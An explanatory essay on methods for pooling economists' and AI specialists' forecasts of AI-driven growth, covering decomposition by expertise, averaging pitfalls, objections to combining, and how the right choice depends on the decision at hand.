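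### Splitting the question by expertise

A growth forecast can be divided by using AI specialists' probability of rapid progress and economists' estimates of the growth it would bring. To explain their variance split, Karger and colleagues invented two forecasters, A and B, who can also serve as a test of this approach. A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% with it and 2.4% without it. For both forecasters, the standard deviation of growth is 0.9 points under rapid progress and 0.6 points otherwise.

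| Method | Expected growth | Chance of growth above 7% |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4.40% | 34.7% |
| B alone | 2.76% | 1.3% |
| Average of their final forecasts | 3.58% | 18.0% |
| Average of each part separately | 3.40% | 12.5% |
| A's probability with B's growth forecasts | 3.84% | 5.3% |
| B's probability with A's growth forecasts | 2.60% | 8.7% |

If A is an AI specialist and B an economist, splitting the question by expertise means combining A's probability of rapid AI progress with B's growth forecasts. This gives higher expected growth than averaging their final forecasts (3.84% against 3.58%), but less than a third as much chance of growth above 7%. A's forecast has a large upper tail because A thinks rapid progress is both likely and would raise growth a great deal, and splitting the question separates those two beliefs. Extreme forecasts usually depend on several unusual beliefs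 at once, so an analyst who splits the question will tend to underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, often without noticing.

Averaging each part separately gives 3.40% because it amounts to averaging all four possible pairings of a probability with a set of growth forecasts, including two that neither forecaster holds. The shortfall of 0.18 points has an exact formula:

average of final forecasts − forecast from averaged parts = covariance between the probability of rapid progress and the growth it is expected to add

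The covariance is positive because A thinks rapid progress is more likely than B does and also expects it to add more growth, 6 points compared with B's 3.6. The covariance would usually be smaller on a real panel. In the 2026 growth survey, the economists' probabilities have a standard deviation of roughly 10 percentage points. If their estimates of the growth added by rapid progress had a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5 with those probabilities, the shortfall would be 0.1 points.

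Karger and colleagues remove the shortfall by reweighting. For each scenario, they weight a forecaster's growth forecast by the probability she gave that scenario. A therefore gets 80% of the weight under rapid progress (40 out of 40 + 10) and 40% otherwise (60 out of 60 + 90). The pooled growth forecasts become 7.6% under rapid progress and 2.24% otherwise. Weighting these by the average probabilities of 25% and 75% gives 3.58% again.

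If rapid progress happens, A will have been the better forecaster of AI, so the reweighting gives A's growth forecast more weight in that case. This makes sense if people who judge AI well also judge its economic effects well. But an analyst splits the question by expertise because she doubts this, so she should leave out the reweighting and accept that her total won't match the average of the final forecasts. The reweighting would make little difference for the real groups. With equal starting weights, AI specialists would get just over 53% of the weight for growth under rapid progress, and economists the rest.

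### Agreement on the answer but not on the reasons

*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) develops a theory of pooling a question in parts. A group first pools its probabilities for some basic claims, called premises, and then derives its other probabilities from those. The paper's example has three claims: that carbon dioxide is above some threshold, that a level above the threshold would make Arctic summers ice-free, and that Arctic summers are ice-free. For AI-driven growth, the equivalent claims are that rapid AI progress will happen, that it would push growth above 10%, and that growth will exceed 10%.

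Splitting the question by expertise gives each group different weights on different premises, which can produce strange results. Suppose Julia, an AI specialist, is certain that rapid AI progress is coming and that it would leave growth below 10%. Karim, an economist, is certain that it isn't coming, but that it would push growth above 10% if it did. If nothing else could push growth that high, both are certain that growth will stay below 10%. But an analyst who takes the AI premise from Julia and the economic premise from Karim will conclude that growth is certain to exceed 10%.

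Dietrich and List prove that no choice of formula avoids this. Suppose the pooled probability of each premise depends only on the members' probabilities for that premise. Suppose also that whenever every member is sure that two premises can't both be true, the pool gives zero probability to both being true. For premises like these two, the analyst must use the same rule for both, so she can't use only Julia's probability for the AI premise and only Karim's for the growth premise. If she also treats the conclusion as a premise, the rule has to be a linear pool with the same weights throughout.

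The analyst can avoid this problem by dropping the requirement about pairs of premises. This is reasonable because, as Dietrich and List note, agreement on a conclusion can be "spurious" when people disagree about its basis. Julia thinks Karim is wrong about AI, and Karim thinks Julia is wrong about the economy, so neither should find the other's support reassuring. But the analyst must then be willing to overrule a unanimous panel. The table above has a mild example, where combining B's probability with A's growth forecasts gives 2.60%, lower than either forecaster's own figure. A finance minister would reasonably want to know why the official forecast is lower than every adviser's.

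### When the borrowed parts do not fit

The people supplying the parts may mean different things by the same words. Suppose A's 40% is the chance that AI surpasses people at cognitive work, and A puts only a 15% chance on robots also matching people at physical work. B's 6% growth forecast assumes both, and B would forecast 4% for the cognitive advance alone. Combining A's 40% with B's 6% gives an overall forecast of 3.84%, as before, but the correct figure is 3.34%. This mismatch is a real risk because respondents to the growth survey who departed from the scenario text mostly assumed slower progress in robotics than in cognitive tasks.

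People who think a scenario is unlikely may also imagine a milder version of it, so B's 6% could be too low for the version that A gives a 40% chance.

Combining one group's overall forecast with another's forecast for a single scenario can also imply growth in the other scenarios that nobody believes. Suppose a ministry keeps the economists' unconditional forecast of 2.5% for the late 2040s and adopts the AI specialists' 5.3% for the rapid scenario. If it then raised its probability of rapid progress to 40%, growth in all other cases would have to average about 0.6%. To avoid this, the ministry would have to raise the unconditional forecast too.

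The same problem arises with quantities linked by accounting, such as GDP growth, which is roughly growth in output per hour plus growth in hours worked. Under rapid progress in the late 2040s, economists forecast 4.0% labour productivity growth and 3.5% GDP growth, which implies that hours shrink by about 0.5% a year. AI specialists forecast 5.0% and 5.3%, which implies that hours grow by 0.3% a year, yet they expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall to 54% by 2050, one percentage point lower than economists expect. Combining the specialists' productivity growth with the economists' implied change in hours gives GDP growth of 4.5%, but at least one of those inputs comes from an inconsistent set of forecasts.

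Official forecasters could make a more serious version of this mistake. The Congressional Budget Office expects 62.1% of adults to be in the labour force in the late 2040s, while the surveyed economists' median for 2050 is 58.3%. If the office adopted the economists' growth forecast but kept its own participation forecast, its projections would include about 10 million workers, and their payroll taxes, that the economists don't expect.

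An analyst can prevent some of these problems when she writes the questionnaire. She can give economists the AI specialists' description of the world they consider likely and ask the economists to forecast growth in that world. She can also ask the same people to forecast every step, from capability through adoption and productivity to growth, even if she later gives some people more weight on some steps. She would then at least see which beliefs tend to go together.

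However, the pace of AI progress also depends partly on how much companies can spend on computing, which depends on how fast AI raises their revenue. An AI specialist's probability of rapid progress may therefore already include an opinion about the economy, and splitting the question into parts can't fully remove it.

### Averaging growth rates or the size of the economy

An analyst who decides to merge the forecasts must still choose whether to average the growth rates or the resulting sizes of the economy. Suppose she gives a 10% weight to growth of 30% a year for the next 25 years and a 90% weight to growth of 3%. The average growth rate is 5.7%, which would make the economy four times as large after 25 years. But growth of 30% would make it about 706 times as large and growth of 3% would make it 2.1 times as large, and the weighted average of those two outcomes is an economy about 72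 times as large.

| What the analyst reports | Size of the economy after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| Median outcome | 2.1 |
| Outcome at the average growth rate | 4.0 |
| Average of the two outcomes | 72 |

All three figures come from the same two forecasts and the same weights. By comparison, applying the linear pool, quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool to the groups' median percentiles gave mean growth of 4.2% to 4.3%. The difference between those two rates would change the size of the economy after 25 years by about 2%.

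The average outcome is so high because of compounding, and 97% of it comes from the 10% chance of explosive growth. The average falls from 72 times the size of today's economy to 9 times if that chance is 1%, and to 4 times if the chance stays at 10% but growth of 30% lasts only 10 years before returning to 3%. So an analyst who reports the average size of the economy is mostly reporting her guesses about the probability and duration of explosive growth, the two numbers she knows least about.

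Without such a tail, it hardly matters whether we average growth rates or outcomes. With equal weight on the economists' 3.5% and the AI specialists' 5.3%, the economy after 25 years is 2.93 times as large if we average the rates and 3.00 times as large if we average the outcomes.

The right figure depends on what the user cares about. Someone who will receive a fixed share of GDP cares about the average size of the economy. If people value each doubling of their income equally, the relevant average is about 3.7 times today's GDP. A government with a fixed debt has to average the ratio of debt to GDP. Suppose its debt equals one year's GDP and doesn't grow after inflation. In 25 years, the debt will be 48% of GDP if growth is 3% and almost nothing if growth is 30%, so the weighted average is 43%. An analyst would forecast 25% using the average growth rate, or 1.4% using the average size of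 the economy. Both forecasts would make the debt look much safer than it is.

The remedy is to calculate the result that matters separately for each forecast, and average last.

### The case against combining

Keith (1996) objects in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that a simple average treats the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is correct, though there is no reason for the two to match. If 20 economists train under the same professor and adopt the same model of growth, their view becomes more common without becoming more likely to be true.

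Granger Morgan, an engineer who interviewed climate experts with David Keith in the 1990s, took a similar position in his 2014 talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. He argued that it is generally better to show the range of expert judgment than to combine it. If experts use very different underlying models, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's judgment. Morgan also noted that analysts choose most panels to cover all the major views in a field, not to represent a population, which is another reason not to weight views by how many panelists hold them.

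Morgan's firmest advice, never to feed a combined distribution into a non-linear model, is too strict for a linear pool. Running the model on the whole pooled distribution gives the same average result as running it separately for each expert and then averaging. The result will be wrong if the analyst averages the inputs first. Debt as a share of GDP, for example, is a non-linear function of growth, so the debt ratio at the experts' average growth rate differs from the average of their debt ratios. The result will also be wrong if she pools several inputs separately and loses the connections between them, as happened when A's and B's forecasts were averaged in parts.

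Morgan's work also raises a more basic question of whether anyone has the relevant expertise. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the 2014 paper on which Morgan based part of the talk, distinguishes topics on which experts can make informed predictions from those on which they can't. In the talk, Morgan says we should be more doubtful the more an outcome depends on how people and societies behave. Growth in the 2040s depends heavily on such behavior. This is a problem for every option, including publishing the groups' forecasts separately, since two forecasts may both be worthless.

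Readers may also mistake the range of forecasts for the range of possible outcomes. Morgan gives the example of the speed of light. For more than two decades, the uncertainty ranges around its official recommended values did not include the value that physicists now accept. If physicists' ranges can be wrong about a constant for that long, actual growth could easily fall outside the forecasts of every group in the survey.

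But forecasts can be combined without giving larger groups more influence. *Hierarchical Fusion Of Expert Opinion In The TBM Application To Climate Sensitivity* (HaDuong, 2008) does this by sorting experts into schools of thought, then combining the schools on the assumption that one of them will prove right, without saying which. It applies the method to the answers 16 climate experts gave in 1995 about how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

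This answers part of Keith's objection, but someone with an unusual theory could gain a lot of influence by being the only member of her school of thought.

### Decisions need weights

The strongest reply to Keith and Morgan is that anyone who acts on the forecasts weights them, even if only implicitly. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a programme that would prevent $100 billion of losses if growth in the late 2040s exceeded 10%. It should fund the programme if it thinks the chance of such growth is above 1%.

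Each group's chance of growth above 10% is roughly its average probability of rapid progress multiplied by its pooled chance of such growth in that scenario. This gives about 0.7% for economists and for superforecasters, and 1.7% for AI specialists. The true figures are somewhat higher, because this leaves out growth above 10% in the other scenarios. On these numbers, buying the programme makes sense only if AI specialists get at least 30% of the weight, so a government implicitly takes a position on that weight whether it buys or refuses. If an official report shows the three figures without combining them, someone in the finance ministry will still choose the weight, probably without explaining it.

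Side-by-side forecasts are also easy to turn into vague words, such as "some experts think explosive growth is possible". Morgan describes a test in which members of the executive committee of the Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to such words. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied among members by a factor of about 10,000.

But the same arithmetic supports keeping the groups apart at first, because it shows when the weights matter. If the programme prevented losses worth less than 60 times its cost, no group's forecast would justify buying it. If it prevented more than about 140 times its cost, every group's forecast would. The government needs to settle the relative weights only for programmes between those two figures. An analyst can find this range before choosing any weights, but can't find it from a merged forecast.

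Some policies make the weights even less important. A government can pass a law now that automatically raises unemployment benefits if the unemployment rate passes a set level. It then pays most of the cost only if the specialists turn out to be right. Lempert, Schlesinger and Bankes, writing in the same issue of *Climatic Change* as Keith, argued for adaptive strategies of this kind for cutting emissions.

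### Matching the method to the decision

A budget office needs to merge the groups' forecasts because it has to publish a single baseline, which the legislature will use to estimate the cost of new laws. It doesn't need to weight the groups for growth to 2030, because their medians agree, but it would have to explain why those medians are higher than most official forecasts. For the 2040s, a median is a better baseline than an average, because a small chance of explosive growth would dominate an average and distort the projections for decades. The office should take growth, workforce participation and wages from the same set of forecasters, so that the projections are consistent with each other.

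A government should also merge forecasts of whatever determines its revenue, which may not be GDP. The economists forecast that rapid AI progress would make GDP in 2050 25% larger than in their unconditional forecast. But they also expect workers' share of output to be 45% instead of 50%, so total pay would be only about 13% larger. Payroll tax revenue would therefore grow much less than GDP.

The groups also disagree less about pay than about GDP. If growth changes steadily between each group's forecasts for the late 2020s and late 2040s, the specialists' forecasts imply a 2050 GDP about 30% higher than the economists' under rapid progress. But the specialists expect workers to receive a smaller share of it, so the gap in total pay is only about 16%. An office that mainly taxes wages therefore has a smaller disagreement to resolve than one that mainly taxes profits.

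Planners insuring against extreme outcomes need the full linear pool of individual forecasts, or separate group forecasts if the choice of weights would change their decision. Medians are useless for this purpose. Karger and colleagues similarly warn that governments can't plan only for the median outcome when the range of outcomes under rapid progress is so wide.

Here, too, forecasting a different quantity can remove the disagreement. AI specialists think growth above 10% under rapid progress is about twice as likely as economists do, but policies to protect workers depend more on job losses than on growth. Today 62% of adults are in the labour force. In the same scenario, the economists' pooled forecasts give about a 14% chance that the share will be below 45% in 2050, while the specialists' give about 16% and the superforecasters' about 10%. A government designing income support could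 use the merged figure without first deciding whose theory of growth is right.

Someone choosing what to research should keep the groups' forecasts separate, because the reasons they disagree show which research would be most useful. A and B differ by 1.64 points in their overall growth forecasts. If they both adopted a 25% chance of rapid progress but kept their own growth forecasts for each scenario, the gap would shrink to 0.2 points. If they instead agreed on growth in each scenario but kept their own probabilities, it would still be 1.44 points. Research on the pace of AI progress would therefore be far more useful to them than research on its economic effects. The opposite is true for the economists and AI specialists in the growth survey, who mostly disagree about growth after rapid progress. A research funder couldn't learn either of these things from the merged forecast of 3.58%.

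Morgan describes an interview method that would help with this. The expert gets a set of cards, each naming a factor that might affect the outcome, such as energy supply, regulation or the automation of research. She ranks them by how strongly each factor influences the outcome, then by how much each adds to her uncertainty. An economist might put the size of the workforce high in the first ranking and low in the second, because it matters a lot for growth but demographers can forecast it fairly well. A research funder needs the second ranking. If an economist and an AI specialist both put the same factor near the top of it but expect different things from that factor, studying it could change both their forecasts.
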